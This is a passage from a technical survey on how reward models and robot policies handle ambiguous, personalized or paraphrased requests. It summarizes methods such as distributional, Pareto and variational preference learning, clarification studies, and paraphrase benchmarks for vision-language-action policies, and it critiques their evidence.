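Rewording the user's request is different because the reward model takes the request as input, so the rewording shifts the whole distribution instead of widening it. A model might score reply A at 7 under "Explain it simply" and at 5 under "Use plain language", with a standard deviation of 0.3 both times. Because both distributions are narrow, a risk-averse rule would barely penalize either. Only comparing the two outputs would reveal that the model treats equivalent requests differently.

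## Inferring distinct intents behind similar words

When annotators disagree about a response, someone who reads the request can usually find a reason. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people judged each pair of responses, mostly to requests from real users. In 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, annotators preferred opposite responses and at least one felt strongly.

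The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. One disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Two valid readings of the task | 20% | 22% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
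| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |

So about a fifth of the disagreements came from ambiguity in the request. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response introduced itself as a database server and the other displayed a database prompt. The complexity category is closest to the vaccine example. A user who had overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" asked for an explanation, and annotators disagreed about how technical it should be.

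Ordinary reward models mostly fail to capture these divisions between annotators. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on combined ratings scored its preferred response 1.57 points higher on average than the other response when annotators agreed, and 0.86 points higher when most of them saw a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the average gap was 1.34 points, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for a tie.

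The researchers assigned causes after seeing the disagreements, which weakens the list of causes as evidence. Any two responses differ in length or format, so a reader could find a plausible reason even for a disagreement caused by a careless click. The three researchers who labeled the causes also agreed only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6.

### Asking the same annotator twice

A real difference in intent should persist when the same person judges the same pair again. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this idea into a test. They prove that anonymous choices between two responses reveal only the average preference. An even split could mean that everyone is choosing at random, that two groups have firm and opposite preferences, or that nobody has a preference but the form required a choice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025)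 proves a related result. Without information about who gave each label, no method that minimizes a total loss over the data can reliably estimate how much preferences vary between types of users.

Let $D_{\text{diff}}$ be the probability that two different annotators disagree about a pair, and $D_{\text{same}}$ the probability that one annotator gives different answers on two occasions. Then

$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

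where $\tau$ is the variance between people's average answers, with a choice of one response counted as 1 and a choice of the other as −1. With the earlier 60/40 split over "Explain it like I'm twelve", two different people disagree 49% of the time, but one person asked twice disagrees with their earlier choice only 30% of the time. If everyone were nearly indifferent and chose reply A (plain, adult) 56% of the time, both figures would be 49%.

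Asking people a question twice doesn't reveal whether they had a preference at all, so Saravanan and colleagues also recommend letting annotators decline to choose. Their test assumes that only a lasting preference links a person's first and second answers, so annotators who remember what they clicked would look more consistent than they are.

The test also needs a lot of data. Its guarantee requires about 9,000 repeated judgments to classify a single pair with 95% confidence at the thresholds used in the paper's simulation. The simulation succeeded with 64 or fewer, plus 512 ordinary labels, but most preference datasets have only one label per pair. A practical method therefore has to combine one person's choices on different pairs.

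### What separate score distributions forget

Distributional preference learning (DPL) doesn't record which score belongs to which interpretation. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues object in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) that this loses information whenever one person's intent affects several judgments.

Suppose half of the users want adult explanations and half want children's stories, and each reply scores 2.0 with the users it suits and 0.5 with the others. A user asks about vaccines and then about volcanoes:

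| The two replies | Total for users who want adult explanations | Total for users who want stories |
|---|---|---|
| Two adult explanations | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| One adult explanation, one story | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Every reply here has the same distribution of scores, so a model that stores only those distributions can't distinguish the lopsided conversation from the even one.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that this is not a problem in ordinary fine-tuning of language models, where the risk of a response depends only on that response's scores. They are right about judging risk, but a system that chooses replies for a particular user needs to learn from that user's earlier choices.

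Their method, POPL, keeps a collection of complete reward functions, each of which should suit one group. To select a reward function, it shuffles the comparisons and goes through them one at a time, keeping only the candidates that rank the current pair correctly. If none do, it keeps all the remaining candidates. It stops when one candidate is left or the comparisons run out. A new shuffle may put another group's comparisons first and so select a different candidate. POPL then makes small random changes to the selected functions and repeats the procedure.

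In a simulation with two groups, POPL recovered both groups' preferences, while an earlier Bayesian method recovered only one. On the jailbreak test that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, POPL scored the harmful response higher 17.6% of the time when it averaged its reward functions and 15.0% when it used a low score among them. The best risk-averse distributional model did slightly better, at 13.4%. This fits the concession about fine-tuning, since the test evaluates one response at a time.

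The theory behind POPL assumes that no labels are wrong. With real data, a mistaken label near the start of a shuffle could eliminate every good candidate. POPL also needs some comparisons from a user or the user's group to determine which of its reward functions to apply.

### Inferring a hidden variable from a few choices

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) shows what a system can gain by identifying the user before it chooses a response. If $p_h$ is the probability that user $h$ prefers A to B, then

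$$\mathbb{E}_h\big[\max(p_h,\,1-p_h)\big] \;\geq\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}_h[p_h],\;1-\mathbb{E}_h[p_h]\big)$$

The right side is the best success rate for a system that makes one choice for everybody, and the left side is the rate for a system that chooses separately for each user. With the 60/40 split, the right side is 56% and the left side is 82%.

A few earlier choices can reveal a lot about the user. Someone who types "like I'm twelve" has a 40% chance of meaning it literally. If the same person once chose a children's story over an adult explanation, that probability rises to 75% by Bayes' rule, and a second such choice raises it to 93%.

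Variational preference learning (VPL) trains a neural network to make this inference without a list of possible intents. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues start with a few comparisons made by one user. A language model turns each prompt and response into a vector. An *encoder* combines these vectors with the user's choices and outputs a Gaussian distribution over a hidden variable $z$, a short list of numbers meant to summarize what this user wants. The system draws a value of $z$ and gives it to the reward model along with a prompt $x$ and a new response $y$. The same response can then get a different score, $r(x,y,z)$, for different users.

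Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the training objective as

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}_{h}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_h)}\big[\log P(y \succ y' \mid x,z)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D_h$ is the set of comparisons by user $h$, $q$ is the encoder's distribution, and $p(z)$ is a standard Gaussian shared by all users. The first term rewards correct predictions of the user's choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula with scores that depend on $z$. The second term penalizes the encoder for moving a user's distribution away from $p(z)$, so the encoder should separate users only when doing so improves the predictions enough. $\beta$ scales this penalty.

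Poddar and colleagues compared VPL with a standard reward model and with DPL. In their Pets data, two simulated users agree on the best and worst of four animals but disagree about the middle two. In UltraFeedback-P, each simulated user cares about one quality of a response, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table gives the accuracy of the predicted choices:

| Data and base model | Standard | DPL | VPL |
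|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, disagreements only (GPT-2) | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two users (GPT-2) | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four users (GPT-2) | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two users (Llama 2 7B) | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |

These are large gains, but the researchers removed the responses on which all the simulated users agreed. A model with one score for everyone can hardly beat chance on the remaining responses. VPL's advantage would be smaller on ordinary data, where people often agree. All the users were simulated, and each new user had to answer a few questions from a fixed survey. Choosing the most informative questions helped, and in a simulated control task it gave the same performance with half as many questions.

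Comparisons also don't determine the scale of the scores, so the scores for one value of $z$ might be many times larger than those for another. Poddar and colleagues therefore tried replacing each response's score with its average probability of being preferred to other responses. This average is the Borda count again, but it is less of a problem here because it covers people who want the same thing.

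VPL is also limited in handling ambiguous wording because $z$ describes a person rather than a request. A parent who wants a castle story for a child's homework on Monday may want an explanation for adults on Tuesday. The model would apply Monday's preference to Tuesday's request unless the encoder also used the current conversation.

### When the model ignores the hidden variable

Kim and Kim found that VPL can stop using $z$ altogether, a failure known as posterior collapse. On UltraFeedback-P, the encoder put users with different preferences into a single cluster. On the simple Pets data, it separated the two types of users with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but still collapsed with an 8-billion-parameter one. Kim and Kim suggest that noisy feedback makes $z$ hard to learn, and that a strong reward model can predict most choices from the prompt and responses alone.

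The objective is another reason. For "like I'm twelve", knowing the user's intent reduces the average loss per comparison by 0.21, from 0.68 to 0.47. Recording which of the two groups a user belongs to adds at least 0.67 to the second term. Since the objective includes this increase for each predicted comparison, separating the groups completely improves the objective only if $\beta$ is below about 0.31. With $\beta = 1$, the reduction in loss can never exceed the increase in the second term, however sharply the groups differ.

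Kim and Kim detect collapse by reversing all of a user's choices and running the encoder again. If the output stays the same, $z$ contains nothing about what the user prefers. In the working encoder, the mean changed sign and the variance stayed about the same. Their method adds a loss that encourages this pattern, and they report that it reduces collapse and improves predictions. However, the reversed choices don't always represent a realistic user, because reversing them also turns a preference for correct spelling into a preference for mistakes.

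### Stating the context in words

Instead of a list of numbers, a model can infer a sentence such as "The user is helping a child with homework" and then judge the replies in light of it. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, divide the error of this procedure into two parts. Let $\Delta_z$ be the true score gap between two replies in context $z$, and let hats mark the model's estimates. Then

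$$\big|\Delta-\hat\Delta\big| \;\leq\; \sum_z p(z\mid x)\,\big|\Delta_z-\hat\Delta_z\big| \;+\; \sum_z \big|\hat\Delta_z\big|\,\big|p(z\mid x)-\hat p(z\mid x)\big|$$

The first sum is the error in judging replies once the context is known, and the second is the error from misestimating the probability of each context. Suppose the model correctly scores A 1.5 points ahead for adult readers and 1.5 points behind for children, but estimates a 20% chance that the reader is a child when the true chance is 40%. It then estimates A's average lead as 0.9 instead of 0.3, and this error of 0.6 equals the second sum. If the model assumes the reader is certainly an adult when the user has a child in mind, the error is 3 points.

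The bound doesn't make the problem easier by itself. Pitis and colleagues note that a context could name the preferred response, which would make judging trivial but leave all the difficulty in inferring the context.

RPR, the dataset of preference reversals from the PRISM tests, was built to evaluate the judging step. GPT-4 Turbo wrote its more than 20,000 examples, and a model that ignores the context can't do better than chance on them. Existing models generally improved when they received a context but sometimes failed to give it full weight. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on these examples outperformed both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The contexts were deliberately clear, however, so real ones would be harder to apply. In other tests, a short profile inferred from 16 to 32 of a user's preferences worked well for a range of requests, although narrower descriptions of what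 mattered in each case worked better.

Users can read and correct a context written in words, but its wording can again affect the score. If the model writes "The reader is a novice" for one user and "The reader has no background" for another, a judge that is sensitive to phrasing may score the same reply differently.

### Reading a command alongside a demonstration

For robots, a person's actions may supply the missing context. *Masked IRL* deals with commands such as "Stay away" that don't specify what to avoid. The user also guides a robot arm through delivering a mug. A language model receives the command, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path bends around a laptop, the model can rewrite the command as "Stay away from the laptop".

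The language model then lists which parts of the robot's surroundings matter for the clarified command. Let $m_j = 1$ if component $j$ of the state $s$ matters and 0 if it doesn't, and let $s^{(j)}$ be the same state with random noise added to that component. Training adds the penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}\mid \ell)-r(s\mid \ell)\,\big|$$

where $\ell$ is the command. This resembles a consistency penalty on paraphrases, but it first works out the intent and then enforces invariance only to what that intent makes irrelevant. A mistake in the first step is costly. If the user meant the table and the model wrote "laptop", the penalty trains the robot to ignore the table.

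The clarified commands included the correct one 76.4% of the time. They also raised the masks' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.67 to 0.78. Commands that were clear from the start scored 0.88. On new preferences, the full method chose the better of two paths 21.4% more often than a standard language-conditioned reward model trained on the ambiguous commands. These figures come from only six simple preferences, each about a single object. The researchers also trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, which a developer without the right answers couldn't identify.

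With clear commands, the standard model needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations as the method to perform equally well. On a real robot, the paths the method chose fell short of the best available path by 44.8% less than the standard model's did. These results support the mask more than the clarification.

### Answering several readings

If the intent remains uncertain, the system can cover more than one. A reply to "Explain it like I'm twelve" could contain an explanation for an adult followed by one for a child. Suppose everyone would score this reply at 1.7, slightly below the ideal 2.0 because of the extra text. Its expected score would be higher than that of either explanation alone whenever the chance of the literal meaning is between 20% and 80%.

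In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) train a language model to list a request's possible interpretations and answer each one. For "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model should write one database query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers. If a request is ambiguous, the reward is *recall*, the share of the correct answers that the model gives. If the request is clear, the reward is *precision*, the share of the model's answers that are correct. The training data needs only the sets of correct answers, not labels for the interpretations.

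On a test set of ambiguous database requests, the trained model found every correct answer 74.1% of the time, compared with 58.8% for a model given ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data. On another set of database requests, which the trained model had not trained on, the figures were 49.1% and 9.1%. Human judges found that about nine in ten interpretations fit the answers that came with them.

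The model was much worse at recognizing clear questions. In conversations about a passage of text, only 40.7% of its answers to unambiguous questions were correct, compared with 40.6% before training. Saparina and Lapata argue that extra interpretations are safer than silently choosing a wrong one. That may be true for a risky database command, but a user who asks for plain language gains nothing from three explanations that differ only in how the model interpreted that phrase.

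### Noticing that a question is needed

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) shows that coding models often give the same wrong answer every time, so the common method of detecting ambiguity by sampling several answers and checking whether they differ can miss it. One task was to find the maximum value in a list of integers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, while the task's tests required the largest integer.

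The researchers drew ten programs per task from three models released in 2025 and counted the tasks on which all ten behaved the same way and were wrong. This happened on 10% to 16% of the original tasks in MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and on 23% to 55% when the descriptions were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. On a set of harder competition problems, making the descriptions vaguer hardly changed the rate, so difficulty probably explains more of the failures there. Ruling out a second interpretation that the model would produce at least 1% of the time requires about 300 samples, which is too many for routine use.

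In simulated conversations, GPT-4.1-mini could ask for clarification only when its programs differed. Its success rate on the ambiguous tasks rose from 36.4% to 46.8% after one question and to 51.3% after several, compared with 75.8% with the original descriptions. On 23% of the ambiguous tasks, it gave a wrong solution without asking anything. It asked about differences between its programs, so if two wrong programs differed only on an unusual input, its question missed the main misunderstanding.

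The same weakness could affect a reward model that infers intents by sampling. If every sample treats "like I'm twelve" as an idiom, the scores will agree, but the parent helping with homework will still get the wrong reply.

### Whether asking helps

*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) requires a clarified request to have a single answer and keep the original meaning. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" has a single answer, but it doesn't clarify a question about who voiced the snake because it changes the meaning. *Asking What Matters* (2026), on software tasks, adds that a clarifying question should be about something that affects success and should be one the user can answer. "Is this for a child?" meets both conditions, but a layperson couldn't answer "Should I cover antigen presentation?"

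A model that asks a good clarifying question must still use the answer correctly. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) trained two small language models on conversations about financial tables. The models almost never asked about ambiguous requests before training, but asked in 68% and 71% of cases afterwards. When they did ask, their final answers were correct only 28% and 18% of the time, partly because they had asked about the wrong thing. In *AQuA* (2026), which covers ambiguous questions about images, two small models answered 80% and 73% of 100 questions correctly after a single hint from GPT-5, but they didn't have to find the right question themselves.

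These rates are low enough to affect whether asking is worthwhile. With the 60/40 split, reply A averages 1.4. Suppose that asking a question subtracts 0.2 for the user's lost patience, and that the reply that follows scores 2.0 if right and 0.5 if wrong. Asking then averages 1.8 if the system always uses the answer correctly, 1.5 if it does so 80% of the time, and slightly less than guessing if it does so 73% of the time. If only 10% of users meant the phrase literally, guessing would average 1.85, which is better than asking even if the system always used the answer correctly.

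Stronger models have a similar trade-off. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user who corrected wrong assumptions. Without special instructions, the model made 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation and hardly ever asked an unnecessary question. Telling it to ask whenever it detected ambiguity reduced wrong assumptions to 0.28, but the average conversation grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns and contained 1.83 repeated questions. Accuracy also fell, from 63.5% to 59.8%. A prompt refined on examples of both kinds of mistake raised the share of conversations without any wrong assumption or needless question from 31.8% to 39.5%.

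### The cost of splitting synonyms

All of these methods can find differences that aren't there. Suppose "Explain it simply" and "Use plain language" mean the same thing, and people choose reply A over the castle story 82% of the time under both, so the true gap between the two replies' scores is 1.5. If a model pools 100 comparisons from the two wordings, its estimate of this gap is typically off by about 0.26. If it treats the wordings as separate intents with 50 comparisons each, the typical error for each wording grows to 0.37, and the two estimates differ by about 0.4 on average, although the true difference is zero.

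For replies of similar quality, such errors can reverse the ranking. Suppose people choose A over reply D, its two-sentence version, 55% of the time under both wordings:

| Comparisons in total | Pooled model ranks D first | Separate models rank A and D in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 28% |
| 400 | 2% | 12% |
| 1,600 | under 0.1% | 0.4% |

With 100 comparisons, the model has a more than one-in-four chance of wrongly inferring that users who write "simply" and users who write "plain language" want different replies. A developer who checked only the fit to the training data would see an improvement, because two separate estimates always fit at least as well as one.

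Pooling also causes errors if the wordings really differ, so the better choice depends on the size of the difference. Let the true gaps under two wordings differ by $d$, with $n$ comparisons for each and a probability $p$ that people choose A. Pooling moves each estimate off target by $d/2$ but halves its variance. Splitting has the smaller average squared error when

$$d > \sqrt{\frac{2}{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

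At $p = 0.82$, the threshold is about 0.52 with $n = 50$ comparisons per wording and about 0.05 with 5,000. The gaps under "simply" and "like I'm twelve" differ by 1.24, which is enough to justify treating those two wordings separately even with little data. A suspected difference of 0.1 between "simply" and "plain language" is too small to justify this without more data.

This choice can also be gradual, with the model pulling the estimates for similar wordings toward each other and letting them move apart as evidence accumulates. The penalty on $z$ in VPL has a similar effect. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) presents a statistical method for rankings and ratings that estimates the number of preference groups along with the other parameters, instead of fixing it in advance. In either case, the developer should test whether separate intents better predict new users' choices.

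Passing that check doesn't prove that the words differ in meaning. If government employees often write "plain language" and also happen to like bullet points, the phrase will predict a preference for bullet points among new users too. The model would then give a bulleted list to a retired teacher who only wanted to avoid jargon.

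## How well scores carry over to wordings not seen in training

No training set contains every way of asking for a plain explanation, so a reward model regularly has to score responses to requests worded in ways not seen in training. How well its scores carry over is easier to test with robot tasks than with explanations, because people can disagree about whether rewording a request for an explanation should change the score. "Open the drawer" and "pull the drawer out" both succeed if the drawer ends up open, so researchers can change the wording and keep the same check.

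Robot research tests two kinds of model. A language-conditioned reward model takes a command and scores what the robot did, while a policy takes a command and moves the robot. If a policy fails after the command is reworded, the new wording probably caused the failure, but there is no score to inspect. A policy that still succeeds may not have used the words at all.

### A learned reward meets new verbs and nouns

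*Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early reward model of this kind, called LOReL. It compares an image from the start of an episode with a later one and estimates the probability that the change between them fulfills a command. Its positive training examples pair a command with an episode it describes, and its negative examples pair a command with an episode that has a different label or with its own episode in reverse. A planner predicts the results of many possible action sequences and carries out the one with the highest score. The prediction model doesn't receive the command, so new wording can affect the robot only through the reward.

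Crowd workers wrote the training labels for a real robot. In the main test of rephrasing, which took place in simulation, a program wrote them instead, producing 2,311 distinct commands for 50,000 episodes of random movement. The researchers then reworded the commands for six tasks. They compared LOReL, which reads commands through a frozen, pretrained language model, with a version that had to learn language from the robot data alone:

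| Command | Success with pretrained language model | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56% | 40% |
| New verb ("rotate faucet left" for "turn faucet left") | 51% | 33% |
| New noun ("move dark cup right" for "move black mug right") | 51% | 39% |
| New verb and noun ("shut cabinet" for "close drawer") | 47% | 17% |
| Creative rewordings by nine volunteers ("spin nozzle left") | 46% | 21% |

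Under the volunteers' wordings, the robot kept about four fifths of its original success rate with the pretrained model and about half without it. This is good evidence that a reward model can use knowledge of synonyms learned from ordinary text, at least for six simple tasks.

The scores themselves may have changed more than these figures suggest, because the planner uses only their order. If "spin nozzle left" halved every score, the robot would behave as before, but an agent rewarded only for scores above a fixed threshold, like the one Bahdanau and colleagues trained, might earn nothing.

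LOReL also can't respond to every new intent. Its only visual input is two images, which don't show how fast the robot moved. It therefore can't determine whether a robot obeyed "close the drawer slowly", even if it represents the meaning of "slowly" perfectly.

### One video, several commands

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to watch a video of a robot, read a task description and rate the result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). A small language model first corrected the spelling and grammar of the descriptions, with instructions not to change their meaning. This removed some variation in wording from the data, but it didn't teach the reward model to handle such variation.

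The larger change is to the intended behavior. Most of the available videos show successes, so Lee and colleagues used language models to write other commands that the same video would fulfill only partly or not at all. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, "place pepper in the shelf" earns partial credit and "clean the pot on the stove" earns none. The researchers also cut videos short to create unfinished attempts.

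These additions made the 4-billion-parameter reward model much more accurate. Its average error on the five-point scale was 1.450 without them, 1.075 with the new commands, and 0.845 with the shortened videos as well. But on RoboArena, the part of the test set with naturally occurring failures, the error was 0.797 without the additions and 0.806 with them. Lee and colleagues point out that RoboArena covers a single robot platform, which was also in the training data. The other failures in the test set were also generated the same way as those in training, so the model's gains on them may have come partly from learning what such examples look like.

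The training and the tests both target sensitivity. No original task description appears in both the training and test data, but a new description could refer to a new task or reword an old one, and the average error combines the two cases. The main results don't compare scores for one video under several paraphrases, so they don't measure robustness to paraphrase.

The data pipeline still needed rules for which words count as equivalent. The model that checks the examples is allowed to accept "towel", "cloth", "napkin" and "rag" as names for the same surface if the color and position match. For the object that the robot handles, it must reject category synonyms, such as "sandwich slice" for "toy cheese". This guards against labeling mistakes, but it can also remove examples that would teach a reward model unusual names for familiar objects.

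### Ten goals under 512 names

DAIL, the method by Xie and colleagues, doesn't learn a reward. It receives recorded rewards and learns a *value function* $Q(s,a,l)$, which is the total future reward an agent can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ under instruction $l$. This function also has to treat synonyms alike and different goals differently. Xie and colleagues define two instructions as different in meaning if, under a policy $\pi$ that is nearly optimal for both,

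$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,|Q_\pi(s,a,l_i)-Q_\pi(s,a,l_j)|\,\big] \geq \delta$$

and as the same if this average difference is at most $\delta/2$. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.2. Instructions whose values differ by 0.08 on average are then the same, those that differ by 0.25 are different, and the definition gives no answer for a difference of 0.15.

Because of the gap between the thresholds, a learner whose estimate of the difference is off by less than 0.1 can't classify two different instructions as the same. The gap also limits the chaining problem of single-threshold tests. If "shut the drawer" matches "push the drawer in", which matches "push the drawer", the values for "shut the drawer" and "push the drawer" can differ by at most 0.2. Longer chains can still connect different meanings.

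The definition is stricter than a comparison of rankings, because doubling every reward under one instruction could make the two instructions count as different even though the best behavior stays the same. The definition also assumes that some policy is nearly optimal under both instructions, which may not be true of "open the drawer" and "close the drawer".

To show why synonyms are a problem, Xie and colleagues put an agent in a small grid world with ten goal positions. Each instruction was an arbitrary number assigned to one of the goals, and the agent wasn't told which. The researchers varied how many instructions there were, from 1 to 512. With fewer than 16, an agent trained with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard method for learning from recorded data, usually reached the right goal. Its success fell sharply as more instructions were added, even when the researchers doubled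 the size of the network.

The amount of data per instruction fell at the same time. From 16 instructions upward, the dataset stayed at 1,024 trajectories, half of them successful, so there were 64 trajectories per instruction with 16 instructions but only two with 512. If the successes were distributed at random, about a quarter of the 512 instructions had no successful example. There were still about 100 trajectories per goal, which would give the learner about 50 times as much data for each instruction, but only if it discovered which numbers meant the same thing. To separate the effect of many wordings from the effect of little data per wording, the experiment would need a version with a fixed number of trajectories per instruction.

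The numbers also make this a worst case, since nothing about 37 and 401 suggests a shared goal, whereas "turn" and "rotate" are related in meaning. Every number in the test had appeared in training, so the experiment tests learning many synonyms, not handling new ones.

### Learning returns and aligning trajectories

DAIL makes two changes to CQL. First, it uses the distribution of returns (total rewards) instead of their average. Suppose an action always earns 0.5 under one instruction, but earns 0 or 1 with equal probability under another. The averages are the same, but the distributions differ. Xie and colleagues measure this difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is 0.5 here and is never smaller than the difference between the averages. They conclude that a learner needs fewer examples to tell instructions apart by their distributions than by their averages.

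The proof doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it compares two amounts of data that would each be sufficient, using formulas whose constants it doesn't show to be equal. The formulas also depend on the number of different meanings but not on the number of wordings, so they can't explain why CQL got worse when ten goals had more names. DAIL still chooses the action with the highest average return, so the distribution can help only by improving what the network learns. The distribution's spread describes uncertainty about outcomes, not about what an instruction means.

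The other addition aligns instructions with behavior. A network condenses each trajectory into a vector, and training makes that vector similar to the embedding of its own instruction and dissimilar to the embeddings of other instructions in the data. Synonyms should end up with similar embeddings because they are paired with similar trajectories. But some of the other instructions will be synonyms of the right one. With ten equally common goals and many names for each, about 10% of them would be. LOReL's negative examples have the same flaw, which Nair and colleagues acknowledge.

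The larger test used BabyAI, a grid world with about 6,000 tasks such as "open a red door". The researchers trained on about 60% of the tasks and tested on the rest as well:

| Method | Success on training tasks | Success on unseen tasks | Unseen "put X next to Y" tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 78.1% | 72.6% | 27.6% |
| CQL with return distributions | 82.2% | 75.1% | 32.0% |
| CQL with alignment | 83.3% | 77.3% | 39.3% |
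| DAIL (both) | 89.2% | 81.7% | 49.1% |

Each addition helped, and using both helped most. DAIL led CQL by 11.1 points on the training tasks and 9.1 on the unseen ones, so it seems to have learned the tasks better in general, not to have generalized better to new ones. The unseen tasks combined actions, colors, objects and places in new ways, but they didn't test new synonyms. DAIL also led on ALFRED, a household simulation with instructions written by people, succeeding in 56.8% of validation tasks compared with 50.4% for CQL. The scenes there varied along with the instructions, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of wording either.

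CQL and DAIL were trained on the same data, so the amount of data doesn't explain why DAIL did better. DAIL may still have done better partly by sharing data between instructions with similar meanings, which would give each meaning more examples. If so, its representation would be responsible for the sharing, but a developer might get much of the same gain by collecting more examples of each meaning.

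### Policies that fail on paraphrases

Vision-language-action models are policies that turn camera images and a command directly into movements. Many of them succeed almost every time on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, but this is weak evidence that they understand the commands. *CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) cites a tiny policy that reads a task number instead of a command and still succeeds 95.8% of the time.

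*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of wording by testing policies on the ten LIBERO tasks that all start from the same scene, so only the command shows which task to do. A policy that ignored the command could complete only about one task in ten. The test commands are 4,092 paraphrases that were not in the training data.

| Policy | Original commands | Paraphrases |
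|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 71.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on these tasks | 97.9% | 64.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on more tasks | 96.1% | 63.7% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% |
| π0.5, with only its action module trained | 78.6% | 39.1% |

New names for objects hurt performance the most. For example, "Turn on the cooktop" was generally harder than "Switch on the stove", which changes the verb instead. In 80% to 96% of failures, the robot's path differed from the correct one early or widely enough to suggest that it was attempting the wrong task rather than failing at the right one. Training only π0.5's action module didn't prevent the drop, although it leaves the model's pretrained language knowledge intact. Freezing the language model was enough to limit LOReL's loss to ten points, but LOReL's reward model had to judge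 results, while π0.5 has to turn the command into movements.

Some of the paraphrases are questionable. "The stove is still off" is a hint, and "Is the stove heating up?" could be a real question. The benchmark also includes each of its 43 paraphrase types roughly equally often, so a policy's average doesn't estimate how often it would fail with ordinary users. But these objections don't apply to "cooktop", and simple synonyms alone caused large drops.

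### Policies that ignore the command

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to show the opposite. It tested ten policies under seven kinds of change, such as new camera angles and new lighting. Rewriting the commands lowered success by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. One of the ten, OpenVLA-OFT, lost only 15.6 points.

When the researchers then deleted the command entirely, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on LIBERO's object tasks. When they instead changed the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object. The policy had apparently learned which movements went with which scene. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) similarly reports policies whose outputs stay the same when the command is corrupted or replaced with meaningless tokens.

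*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tests policies on 28 simulated tasks under four language conditions: a paraphrase, a command for another task, random words, and no command. Of the two policies tested, ACT was largely unaffected by these changes but handled visual changes worse than π0.5. A policy that is unaffected by missing or wrong commands is probably not using the commands. An average over the four conditions is hard to interpret, because a good policy should still succeed under a paraphrase but, if success means completing the original task, should fail when given a command for another task.

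A policy that follows commands isn't necessarily robust to paraphrase either. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of a small policy, SmolVLA, that switched tasks when the command changed. Adding two ordinary, irrelevant words to the command cut one version's success rate by 76 points. They also found that the LIBERO-Plus benchmark adds text such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381" to 84.7% of its commands, including those in its visual tests. Removing this text raised SmolVLA's success rate by up to 51.7 points but changed the rates of eight other policies by at most 8.2 points. A low score on a camera test could therefore partly reflect sensitivity to wording.

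The choice of benchmark also affects which policy ranks highest. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the policy with the highest average on LIBERO-Plus came fourth on LIBERO-Para. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a more informative design. It starts from the same scene three times, with the original command, a paraphrase, and the command for a different task, to test both invariance to rewording and sensitivity to a change of task.

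### Training a policy on other paraphrases

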